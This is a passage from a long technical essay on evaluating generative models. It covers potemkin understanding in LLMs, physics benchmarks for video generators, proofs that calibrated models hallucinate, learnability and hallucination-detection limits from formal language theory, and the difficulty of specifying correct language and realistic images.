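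"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as a valid or invalid use of it. The correct interpretation is f*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of texts that a person can label entirely correctly only if their interpretation is f*. A model that labels the whole keystone correctly but whose f differs from f* has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of Russian legend. Exams written for people are therefore safe tests of a model's understanding only if any misunderstanding a model can have is one that people can also have.

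The team tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used definitions as the initial test of understanding, on the grounds that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands it. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, the team then asked the model to recognise examples, write one under given constraints and edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

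The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. When asked to recognise examples, they got about 27% of the answers wrong. The paper reports this as a 55% failure rate because it scales the figure so that random guessing, which would get half the answers wrong, scores 100%. Results varied considerably between models, with Claude failing 23% of the writing tasks and Qwen2-VL 62%. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly answered that they didn't rhyme.

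These combinations of answers are strange, but the 40% doesn't measure how far models fall short of people. The argument rests on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but many students can recite a definition they can't apply. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would show how much of the gap is unique to models. Some labels are also disputable, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

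Mancoridis and colleagues point out that exam scores still predict performance on similar questions. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample of the same kind. It is riskier to predict performance on a different task, such as advising patients, from a medical exam score. A failure rate measured on randomly drawn queries doesn't depend on such a prediction, so it is valid whether or not the model understands anything.

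### Realistic videos and impossible physics

Motamed and colleagues built the Physics-IQ test from 66 filmed scenes, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They filmed each scene twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a written description, and generates the next five seconds. The score combines four comparisons with the real video: where movement happens, when it happens, how much there is, and how closely the pixels match. Two real recordings of the same scene would score 100.

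OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic videos but was the worst of eight models at predicting what would happen, scoring 10.0. The best, a version of Google's VideoPoet that used several starting frames, scored 29.5. To measure realism, the team showed the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each scene and asked which one was generated. Gemini's accuracy was 55.6% for Sora, close to guessing, and between 74.8% and 86.9% for the others.

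Some errors were obvious to a person. When the generator Runway Gen 3 continued a video of a burning match approaching a glass of water, a candle appeared from nowhere and was lit. Each frame looked real, but the sequence was impossible. Other continuations were accurate, such as VideoPoet's video of paint smearing on glass.

The correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46, which was not statistically significant. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.36. This is evidence against a strong positive link among these models but is compatible with a weak one. The eight models are not fully independent, because they include two versions each of VideoPoet and Lumiere. Sora also has a large influence on the result. Its videos often cut to another shot, which lowers its physics score even though a cut breaks no law of physics.

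In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the test and found more problems of this kind. Of the 198 videos that models have to continue, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the physics. For example, one description of a ball rolling towards a rubber duck left out the ball's speed, so neither a person nor a model could predict the outcome. The team rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movement and changed the score so that each scene counts equally.

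On the corrected test, six newer models scored between 25.3 (P-Video) and 34.8 (Grok Imagine Video), and their order changed considerably. Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third. Better descriptions alone raised Sora 2's original score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the model moved the camera less, but this recovered only about 13 of the 87 points it had been short of a perfect score. With the original descriptions, Sora 2 had scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, much higher than its 12.7 in April 2026.

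Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MMGR*, asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge generated videos of everyday physical events and sports. An output succeeded only if it passed on physics, motion, realism and following the prompt. These are the average pass rates over 50 prompts, leaving out motion:

| Model | Realism | Physics | Following the prompt | All four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
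| Sora 2 | 92% | 86% | 72% | 70% |
| Veo 3 | 88% | 71% | 59% | 51% |
| Wan 2.2 | 84% | 51% | 30% | 24% |

Of Wan 2.2's sports videos, 96% looked realistic, but only 21% met all four criteria. Much of that gap arises because only 21% followed the prompt. Comparing the model's average pass rates for realism (84%) and physics (51%) is fairer.

The three models rank the same on realism as on physics, unlike in Physics-IQ, but three models are too few to establish a relationship. Realism scores varied by 8 percentage points while physics scores varied by 35, so realism was a poor measure of how much the models differed on physics. People who checked the judge's physics labels for Veo 3 agreed with only 65% of them, so these figures are rough.

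Cai and colleagues' puzzle results are more reliable, because a program can check the answers exactly. None of the three video models produced a correct sudoku, while two text models solved about 65% of the same puzzles. On school maths problems, Veo 3's videos ended with the right answer 74% of the time, but only 12% also showed valid working, so a correct final frame was weak evidence that the earlier steps were correct.

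### Falsehoods that come from good prediction

A model can state falsehoods without misunderstanding anything. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model whose probabilities match its training text will state falsehoods about certain facts, even if the text contains no errors. Their example is the statement that a named person had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. No rule determines whether such a statement is true, so a model that hasn't seen the statement can't work out whether it is true.

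Suppose half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch that appears nowhere in the training data. A model that matches the distribution of real posts must then give about half its probability to lunches that aren't in its training data. It has no information about which of these took place, and there are far more plausible lunches than real ones, so nearly all the unseen lunches it describes will be false. The model could avoid this by repeating only lunches from its training data, but then its probabilities would no longer match those of real posts.

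To estimate the share of unseen facts, Kalai and Vempala use a method known as Good–Turing. They count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data and divide by the number of training documents, n. If many facts have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

rate of falsehoods ≥ (facts seen once / n) − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

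*Miscalibration* measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real text. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text.

With a million posts, half of them about lunches mentioned only once, the first term is 0.5 and the last is 0.007. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact, the third term is 0.0003. A perfectly calibrated model would then describe a false lunch at least 49% of the time. If the miscalibration is 0.3, the lower limit falls to 19%.

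The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from a fixed source, and each contains at most one such fact and no false ones.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- No unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

*True* also has a narrow meaning here. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a fact in this framework is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a statement that is true in the ordinary sense but that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a falsehood.

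*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to models that respond to prompts, including those that reason or search for information. It argues that the usual training goals lead to errors even with error-free data, and that this doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time. In one example, three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

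Neither paper shows that every chatbot must invent facts. Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that hallucination is not inevitable, because developers can train a model further to make fewer false statements at the cost of calibration. OpenAI reported that this later training reduced GPT-4's hallucinations but made its probabilities less accurate on a multiple-choice exam. The bound also gives no reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in facts that appear many times. Book and article titles usually appear more than once, so invented references probably have another cause, such as limited capacity. (Whether a program can detect hallucinations in general is a separate question with its own impossibility results.)

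The result undermines the common argument that a model that makes things up doesn't understand what it says. Kalai and Vempala say that even an ideal, superintelligent model should be expected to hallucinate if it is trained to predict accurately. They also cite evidence that a model's internal activity, or its answers to further questions, can often reveal which statements it made up. An invented lunch may therefore show only that the model was doing what its developers trained it to do.

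### From odd errors to missing understanding

People also make mistakes about things they understand. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although they know that the story is about Noah. Psychologists conclude that people sometimes answer from a rough match between the question and what they remember, not that these people have no concept of Noah. One continuation isn't enough to determine whether GPT-3's story about grape juice was a similar slip or the model had no usable knowledge about juice.

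Repeating the question would help show whether an error is random or reflects a misunderstanding. If a model says that grape juice is poisonous in one out of 10,000 samples, and otherwise answers questions about juice correctly, the error looks random. If it makes the same mistake in most samples, in different wordings and in related tasks such as planning a children's party, a missing or wrong concept is a better explanation.

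Sceptics could reply that the type of error matters more than the number. A person who explains a rhyme scheme correctly and has plenty of time rarely writes four lines that don't fit it. This is a reasonable point, and it is why Mancoridis and colleagues look at combinations of answers instead of single mistakes. But such errors show that models organise their abilities differently from people, not that they lack understanding. The argument also depends on the test being fair, and Sora 2's doubled score shows how much a badly worded question can affect the result.

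Past predictions about what models can't do are another reason for caution. Rädsch and colleagues report that the highest score on the original Physics-IQ test had reached 62.6, about twice the best score in the first study. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the image generator Nano Banana Pro wrote out correct solutions to 98% of a sample of school maths problems. These results refute any claim that image and video generators can't do such tasks. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because developers can train on a well-known test or choose outputs that score well on it. New versions of the problems are a better check than the originals.

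### Predicting where failures cluster

The distinction between realism and understanding is useful if it helps an evaluator predict failures they haven't seen yet. Attributing a failure to a lack of understanding doesn't help with this if the failure is the only evidence that the model didn't understand. The evaluator has to measure understanding on other tasks.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about 100 drugs, each asked about equally often. Before looking for dangerous answers, an evaluator asks it to state each drug's maximum dose, sort sample prescriptions into safe and unsafe, and correct a faulty one. It gives inconsistent answers for ten drugs. If one in 1,000 answers about those ten is dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 about the rest, the ten drugs account for 92% of the dangerous answers. A test of 3,000 random queries has a 28% chance of finding at least one dangerous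 answer, while a test of 3,000 queries about the ten drugs has a 95% chance.

Those failure rates are invented, and a real check may not work as well. To find out, the evaluator would have to test both groups of drugs and compare their failure rates. This requires many answers when failures are rare, since 3,000 clean answers about the other 90 drugs would only show that their failure rate is below about 0.1%. The evaluator could use fewer answers by testing whether the check predicts milder, more common errors, but dangerous errors may not occur with the same drugs.

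The consistency check is also useful only if it predicts dangerous answers better than simpler measures do, such as a drug's rarity in the training data. Kalai and Vempala's theory implies that invented facts should be most common where the training data mention each fact only once, and a developer can count those mentions without testing the model's understanding. Chen and colleagues' image generators also tended to do worse on things that were rare in their training captions.

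Vafa and colleagues' taxi experiment shows what a useful check might look like. The models seemed almost perfect on ordinary rides, but comparing routes that ended at the same junction exposed errors in their internal map, and the models did badly when they had to take detours. A developer who had run only the first two tests would have had good reason to test detours next. Such a check is harder to design for medical advice, because there is no complete set of correct answers to compare the model with.

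Even a good check of understanding would miss some failures. Whisper invented sentences mostly where recordings contained little speech, and testers could not have predicted this by quizzing it on the speaker's topic. Because outputs are sampled randomly, a model can also give a terrible answer about a drug after passing every check on that drug. Finding these failures still requires random testing, which testers can do without deciding whether the model understands.

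## Can correct language be described precisely enough for an evaluator to check it?

Random testing still depends on someone deciding which outputs are wrong. For language, they have to apply at least four standards, including grammar, meaning, truth and suitability. Suppose a chatbot has to state the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult, usually 4 grams. "Adults can taking 4 grams a day" is ungrammatical. "The dose sleeps 4 grams" is grammatical but has no clear meaning. "Adults can take 40 grams a day" is clear but false. "Adults can take 4 grams a day" is true in general but unsuitable as a reply to someone with severe liver disease.

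A *specification* states what outputs must satisfy, precisely enough for someone to check a single output against it. Researchers have come closest to writing one for grammatical form, but form has the least to do with severe failures, since a sentence recommending a lethal dose can be grammatical.

### Grammatical form

A *formal language* is a set of strings, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols, which can be letters or whole words. If English were such a set, a checker would only have to determine whether an output belongs to it. Nobody can list the set, because a speaker can always make a sentence longer. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed describing it with a grammar, a finite list of rules that produces all the grammatical sentences and no others. A toy grammar needs only three rules:

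- sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase
- noun phrase → "the nurse" or "the patient"
- verb phrase → "smiled" or "thought that" + sentence

These rules produce "the nurse smiled", "the patient thought that the nurse smiled" and so on without limit. The grammar is *context-free*, meaning that each rule replaces one symbol regardless of what surrounds it. A program can check a sentence against a context-free grammar in time at most proportional to the cube of the sentence's length. A complete context-free grammar of English would therefore be a usable specification of form.

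Stuart Shieber proved in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language* (1985) that no such grammar exists for Swiss German. In some of its subordinate clauses, the nouns come first and the verbs follow in the same order. The clause for "we let the children help Hans paint the house" runs "we the children Hans the house let help paint". The verb for "help" requires its noun to be in the dative case, while "let" requires the accusative. The core of the proof has four steps:

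1. Keep only clauses with some number of accusative nouns, then some number of dative nouns, then repetitions of "let", then repetitions of "help", inside a fixed frame.
2. Among these, the grammatical clauses are those with m accusative nouns, n dative nouns, m "let"s and n "help"s.
3. Filtering a context-free language with a simple pattern like the one in step 1 always leaves a context-free language.
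4. No context-free grammar can produce exactly the clauses in step 2. It can match items in nested pairs, like brackets, but these pairs cross.

The proof assumes that the number of verbs has no upper limit, although people struggle to follow more than a few. Even if that assumption holds, crossing pairs aren't a serious obstacle for an evaluator, because slightly more powerful grammars can handle them and programs can still check sentences against those grammars in a reasonable time.

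A more practical difficulty is that nobody has written a complete grammar of any natural language. Edward Sapir wrote in *Language* (1921) that "all grammars leak". Rules that cover most of English still exclude some sentences that speakers accept, or allow some that they reject. Speakers also disagree with each other. "The wound needs cleaned" is ordinary English in much of Scotland and a mistake in London, so anyone building a checker would first have to choose which variety of English it should accept.

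### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky thought that probability couldn't determine which sentences are grammatical. His examples were "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". In 1957 he could fairly assume that neither had ever occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore treat them as equally remote from English, even though speakers recognise only the first as grammatical.

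Fernando Pereira replied in *Formal Grammar and Information Theory* (2000) that this holds only for models that give all unseen word pairs the same probability. He used a model that sorts words into hidden classes and predicts each word from the class that the previous word suggests:

P(next word | previous word) = sum over classes of P(class | previous word) × P(next word | class)

The phrase "green ideas" may never appear in the model's training text, but many words like "green" appear there before many words like "ideas". A version with 16 classes, trained on newspaper text, made Chomsky's first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

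This refutes the claim about statistical models in general, but it doesn't make probability a specification of correct language. The comparison works because both sentences contain the same words. A long grammatical sentence about an obscure disease can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one about the weather, so no single probability cutoff separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

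Chomsky's sentence is also a poor example of nonsense. The poet John Hollander used it as the last line of a poem about sleep and crimson thoughts, where it makes a kind of sense. A checker that rejected every sentence without an obvious literal meaning would reject much poetry along with real errors.

### Meaning and truth

The logician Richard Montague claimed there is no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the formal languages of logic. He supported this by writing exact rules for small parts of English in *English as a Formal Language* (1970) and *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1973). Each rule that combines words also combines their meanings, so the meaning of a sentence follows from its words and structure.

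Take "every nurse smiled". In a simplified version of Montague's method, "nurse" stands for the set of nurses and "smiled" for the set of people who smiled. "Every" stands for an operation on two sets, which gives "true" if the first set lies entirely inside the second. Combining "every" with "nurse" gives a test that any set passes if it contains all the nurses. Applying the test to the set of people who smiled gives

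for every x, if x is a nurse, then x smiled

A program with a list of the nurses and a list of the people who smiled could check this. The method also shows where a sentence is ambiguous. "Every nurse checked a chart" can mean that each nurse checked some chart, possibly a different one for each nurse, or that they all checked the same chart. Montague's rules produce both readings by assembling the sentence in different orders. If three nurses each checked a different chart, the first reading is true and the second is false, so an evaluator has to know which reading the model's user would understand.

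Montague's 1973 fragment of English contains only a few dozen words and has no plurals, questions or commands. Linguists have since extended his approach a long way, but not to everything people say. A larger gap is that it leaves the meanings of most individual words unspecified. His rules determine how the truth of "every nurse smiled" depends on who smiled, but not what counts as smiling. For "this dose is safe", nearly all the difficulty is in specifying what counts as safe.

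Even a complete theory of meaning would only give the conditions under which a sentence is true, and the evaluator would still need the facts to check them. To judge whether a reply is suitable, it would also need facts about the listener. A formal definition can include these by having the evaluator judge pairs of a situation and a reply, instead of replies alone. "Adults can take 4 grams a day" can then be correct for one patient but not for another. This makes the definition tidy, but someone still has to decide which pairs are correct.

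### Learning a language from correct examples

If nobody can write the specification, a program might learn it from examples. E. Mark Gold started the theory of this in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In his model, an opponent chooses a target language from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is the target, without being told whether it is right. It *identifies* the language in the limit if its guesses are always correct from some step onwards, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that step.

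The setting resembles how children learn to speak. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) points out that children hear mostly correct sentences. The setting also resembles the first stage of training a language model, which uses a huge amount of text that nobody has marked for errors.

Suppose the strings are integers, and the target is either all integers or all integers up to some unknown k, where k is at least 1. If the examples so far are −3, 7 and 2, the target could be all integers, all integers up to 7, all integers up to 8 and so on. Adding more examples can't show whether the target has an upper limit, because every finite list has a largest number, m, and fits both "all integers" and "all integers up to m".

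A learner that always guesses "all integers up to m", where m is the largest integer shown so far, is eventually right if the target has a limit and never right if it doesn't. No strategy works for every target. An opponent can show integers up to 1 until the learner guesses "up to 1", then integers up to 2 until it guesses "up to 2", raising the limit by one each time. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the opponent stays at that limit and the learner fails on that target. Otherwise, the opponent eventually shows every integer, so the target is "all integers" and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

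Dana Angluin showed in 1980 exactly when identification is possible. Each candidate language must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its strings that is not fully contained in any candidate that is a smaller part of that language. The learner also needs a way to find these sets, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes. "All integers" has no tell-tale, since any finite set of integers also fits inside "all integers up to k" for a large enough k. Angluin's condition fails even for the collection of all regular languages, which are simple enough for a machine with fixed, finite memory to recognise.

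Johnson (2004) describes a common argument in cognitive science that children, who get little information about what is ungrammatical, must have an inborn ability that stops them from adopting too permissive a language. Whether or not this is true of children, the mathematics allows a learner to succeed if the candidate languages are restricted in advance. An evaluator would need prior knowledge of the language to restrict them.

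### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's setting but required the learner to output a new string from the target language after each example, instead of naming the language. They proved that a single algorithm can eventually do this without error for every countable list of infinite languages (a list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

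In the integer example, the learner can output any unseen integer below m. Every candidate that contains m also contains everything below it, so the learner never makes a mistake, even though it may never determine whether a limit exists.

The general algorithm uses the same idea. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises what it does at step t:

1. Discard every candidate that lacks one of the examples so far.
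2. Form a sequence from the remaining candidates in which each language lies inside all the earlier ones.
3. Find the last language in the sequence whose number on the original list is at most t, and output an unseen string from it.

After enough examples, the target is in the sequence and every later language is a subset of it, so the output is correct.

This proves that producing correct language can be easier than knowing what correct language is. The result is a mathematical counterpart to the gap between realism and understanding, though it doesn't show whether real models work this way. The method avoids errors by being cautious, and it can end up generating only a very small fraction of the target language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes to hallucination and its later narrowness to *mode collapse*, in which a generator produces only a small part of the variety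 it should.

### Hallucination and breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this trade-off is usually unavoidable. As their generator trains on more random examples, it must become able to produce every unseen string in the target language and nothing outside it. For most collections of candidate languages, no generator in a large class can do both, including models that predict one token at a time.

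The integer example shows why. After seeing numbers up to m, a generator that can produce every integer will err if the correct integers have an upper limit, while one that stops at m will miss infinitely many correct answers if they don't. A model can easily avoid falsehoods by giving up breadth, as in Kalavasis and colleagues' extreme case of a model that only outputs "I am a language model." Kalai and Vempala's bound on calibrated models is a separate result about probabilities, not about what a generator can produce.

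The result depends on a strict definition of breadth, under which missing a single string counts as a failure. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) instead measures the share of the target language that a generator produces over time. For any countable collection of languages, its algorithm produces at least half of the target and makes only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half when the generator may not repeat examples, because the opponent can reveal the other half first. The trade-off is therefore much less severe for a generator that keeps learning and needs to cover only a large part of the language.

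### Detecting errors

An evaluator has a different task from a generator. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program that learns from examples of correct language can tell if a generator ever produces anything incorrect. For any given string, the program can test whether the generator can produce it. The program succeeds if its verdict is correct from some step onwards.

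They proved that detection is possible for exactly the collections in which identification is possible. At step t, a detector can take an identification algorithm's current guess at the language and go through the first t possible strings. If the generator can produce one that lies outside the guessed language, the detector outputs "errs". Once the guess is right, the detector will eventually find any error.

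Conversely, a learner can use a working detector to identify the target language. It compares each candidate language with the examples to remove those that lack a correct string. It also runs the detector on each candidate, as if the candidate were a generator, to remove those that contain an incorrect string. Eventually, the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is the target. A working detector would therefore give a method of identification, which Gold and Angluin ruled out for most collections.

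In the integer example, suppose a generator produces all integers. It never errs if the target is "all integers", but if the target is "all integers up to 100", it errs whenever it outputs a larger number. No finite list of correct examples distinguishes the two cases, and the opponent can defeat any detector with the earlier strategy.

Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, which is mistaken. They claim that no detector exists when the candidate languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But each of these languages is defined by its smallest number, so a learner that guesses "the multiples of the smallest number seen so far" will eventually be right. Identification is therefore possible, and by their own theorem, so is detection. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, because its proof doesn't use the example.

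Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives labelled errors. Gold had already studied this kind of information. In his abstract, as listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, he calls a list of correct strings a *text* and a source that reports whether each string is correct an *informant*. In Karbasi and colleagues' version, an opponent must go through every possible string and label each one truthfully. The detector gives the verdict "does not err" until it finds a string labelled incorrect that the generator can produce, and then switches to "errs". If the generator errs, one of its errors will eventually appear with a label, so the verdict is eventually right. The detector doesn't need the list of candidates to do this.

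In the example, the detector waits for a label that marks some integer as incorrect. If the limit is 100, the label on 101 is enough. If there is no limit, the verdict "does not err" is correct from the start, but the evaluator can never be sure of it, since the next label might mark an integer as incorrect. Similarly, a test that finds no errors can't assure the evaluator that the model never makes them.

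Karbasi and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for training language models with human feedback. The result does support collecting labelled errors as well as correct text. But their proof requires every incorrect string to be labelled eventually, and real feedback covers a tiny share of possible outputs. They leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

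### Errors that become rarer but never stop

Most of this theory requires the generator to eventually stop making errors, which real language models don't do. Three papers from 2026 instead allow errors to continue forever at a limited rate.

*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) defines precision as the share of outputs that are correct as the number of outputs grows without bound. A generator that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has a precision of 1, although it never stops making errors. It makes 19 errors in its first million outputs and 29 in its first billion.

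Allowing such errors can greatly increase coverage when the opponent permanently withholds part of the target language. If the examples cover 1% of the language, the best known guarantee is 0.5% coverage for a generator that eventually stops making errors and 99% for one whose errors become increasingly rare. The second generator can occasionally try strings from outside the part it has seen. Many of these guesses may be wrong, but its precision stays at 1 as long as the share of wrong strings among all its outputs tends to zero.

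*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines to language generation. It ranks strings by preference, such as simpler proofs before more complicated ones, and counts a string only if the generator produces it in time. For some collections of languages, a generator that eventually stops making errors can't guarantee that it will produce any positive share of the target language on time, however generous the deadlines. The opponent can make the target look like a much smaller language for a long time. To avoid errors, the generator has to stay within that smaller language, so it misses the deadlines for the rest of the target.

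If errors only have to become rarer, a generator can produce half of the target on time, as long as the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank. For example, if the string ranked i is due by step i², the error rate after t steps can't fall faster than 1/√t, but the generator can produce half of the target on time with an error rate that falls slightly more slowly.

Errors can also be unavoidable for other reasons. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, describe a tree in which every node has two branches below it. A node at depth d holds d strings, and each candidate language consists of all the strings along one infinite path. After seeing an example from a node, the generator can safely output another string from that node. It risks an error only when the opponent choosing the examples reveals the last unseen string there. The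 generator must then guess the next branch, and the opponent can choose the other one. Completing m nodes takes at least m(m + 1)/2 examples, so a million examples allow at most 1,413 errors, a rate of about 0.14%. The rate tends to zero, but no generator can avoid errors forever.

They also show that any error rate above zero is the lowest achievable for some collection. In the extreme case, the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, the opponent can prevent a generator from ever producing a correct string.

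However, this hierarchy exists only for uncountable collections, which have too many languages to number. Every grammar, program or written rulebook is a finite text, and finite texts can be numbered. Any collection of languages that people could describe one by one is therefore countable, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually generates without error from any language in it. The hierarchy is good evidence that error rates matter in the theory, but it doesn't imply a minimum error rate for chatbots.

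Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that a generator can have a low error rate because it repeats a few correct strings. If 990 of 1,000 outputs are the same correct sentence and the other ten are all different and wrong, the error rate is 1%, but ten of the eleven distinct outputs are wrong.

### Applying the theory to real models

All these results concern what happens in the limit, but an evaluator has to decide after a finite test. Even the positive results often give no bound on the number of examples needed. Suppose there are only two candidate languages, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner can identify the target by guessing "even" until it sees a string of odd length, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that no fixed number of examples is always enough. For generation, they prove that a fixed number is enough when the list of candidates is finite. In this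 example, the generator can output strings of even length, since they belong to both candidates.

The impossibility results don't all depend on a worst-case order of examples. Kalavasis and colleagues proved their trade-off for random examples, and Karbasi and colleagues say that their results also hold for random data. But the results still assume a worst-case choice of target language. An impossibility result means that every method fails on some language in the collection, and English might not be one of those.

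Real data also fall short of the theory's assumptions by leaving out most correct statements. Kleinberg and Wei show that omitting just a few strings can make an identifiable collection unidentifiable. Suppose the candidates are "all integers" and, for each positive integer k, "all negative integers plus 1 to k". Only the first contains 0, so a learner can guess that the target has an upper limit until 0 appears. If the examples never include 0, the original problem returns, because any finite set of them also fits a candidate with a large enough k.

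Karbasi and colleagues' detector also determines only whether a generator can err at all, while an evaluator usually wants to know how often it errs. A language model sampled in the usual way can almost always err, so learning this leaves its failure rate unknown. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that decide whether errors exceed some threshold, which would be more useful. But Strauss and colleagues note that an infinite set of strings has no uniform distribution, so an error rate has no meaning until someone chooses how likely each string is. A failure rate requires a stated population of queries for the same reason.

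The theorem also doesn't rule out checking a single output. For one fixed string, a trivial detector succeeds in the limit by labeling the string "wrong" until it appears among the correct examples, which it eventually will if and only if it is correct. Despite succeeding in the limit, this detector is useless to an evaluator because it would label every new correct sentence "wrong" for an unknown length of time. Likewise, failure in the limit doesn't rule out a detector that is right often enough to be useful.

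Truth is also more complicated than membership in a set, because some real statements are neither clearly accurate nor clearly inaccurate. Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes detection harder still. Their argument is plausible for detecting every error but less convincing for severe failures, which may be much easier to recognise than borderline ones. The theory can't capture this difference, because a wrong date and a lethal dose each count as one error.

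The theory also doesn't explain most of the mistakes that real judges make. In Barański and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini missed many of Whisper's hallucinations even when it was given the correct transcripts. It didn't have to infer the right answer from examples, so the difficulty of identification can't explain why it missed them.

These impossibility results apply to an evaluator who must learn an unknown language from correct examples. An evaluator who already knows that the limit is 100 can check any integer with one comparison. Likewise, a hospital can require that no dose in a generated prescription exceed the maximum in its drug list, and a program can check that property without a definition of correct English.

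## Can a realistic image be given a precise definition?

A program can check a generated dose against a drug list, but most errors in a picture can't be checked against a number. To find malformed pedestrians in a generated street scene, the program would need a description of what pedestrians look like. Some researchers have tried to describe objects by their parts. Others ignore the parts and ask whether an image could plausibly have come from the same source as real photographs.

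### Defining a pedestrian

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) discusses the problem for self-driving cars. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, assumes that engineers can state completely what each piece of safety-critical software must do, but nobody can do this for software that recognises pedestrians.

A definition of a pedestrian can exclude real pedestrians, include other objects, or both. "A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected" excludes a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind a road sign, but includes shop-window mannequins. A looser condition, such as "less than 8 feet tall", covers practically every pedestrian but also nearly every dog and postbox.

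The main difficulty would remain even if engineers wrote the first condition in formal logic, with exact-looking terms such as Leg(x) and Torso(x). The program receives only pixel values, so it can't evaluate Leg(x) until someone defines a leg. A leg in loose trousers, half hidden by a car door, is about as hard to define as a pedestrian, and a definition that uses "knee" and "ankle" requires definitions of those too. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem.

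One proposal is to describe the body with a jointed wire frame that software can fit directly to the pixels. A method of this kind, the Deformable Part Model, has worked for detecting pedestrians, but its developers still train it partly on example images, so what counts as a leg depends on the legs in those examples.

Engineers can sometimes avoid having to define a concept such as "pedestrian". If a car only has to avoid collisions, they can require it to detect every obstacle within 10 metres, which radar and lidar can do without that definition. But if the car can't avoid both of the obstacles in front of it, it has to identify which one is a person. Someone evaluating an image generator usually needs the concept too, because they want to know whether the person in the picture looks right.

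### Image grammars

In *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, Zhu and Mumford (2006) tried to write a grammar for images like those linguists write for sentences. Their grammar divides a scene into objects, objects into parts, parts into simple visual elements and those elements into pixels. Because the rules reach the pixels, "leg" no longer has to be an undefined term. The grammar is stochastic, so it gives probabilities to the alternatives, and it also describes how neighbouring parts relate.

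A grammar for clocks might require two or three hands and one of four kinds of frame, and allow Arabic numerals, Roman numerals or none. These few rules describe 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 kinds of clock. Further rules would make the hands meet at the centre.

The mathematician Ulf Grenander had begun a more general theory of this kind, *pattern theory*, in the 1970s. It describes patterns as arrangements of elements, which he called generators, with rules for which elements can join and a probability for each arrangement. It also models the distortions that turn an ideal pattern into what a camera records.

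Working grammars covered very little of the visual world. *Bottom-Up/Top-Down Image Parsing with Attribute Grammar* (Han and Zhu, 2011) describes a grammar with six rules for arranging rectangles in a scene. Its only basic element is the flat rectangle, which, unlike a leg, has an exact geometric definition.

Images are also harder to divide into parts than sentences. A 16-word sentence can be cut in two at 15 places, but a 16-pixel image can be divided into two regions in 32,767 ways if the regions can have any shape. Like grammars of English, image grammars also accept some things they should reject. The clock grammar would accept a clock that shows half past three with its hour hand pointing exactly at the 3, unless someone had added a rule that the hour hand moves between the numerals.

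### Exact descriptions of simulated scenes

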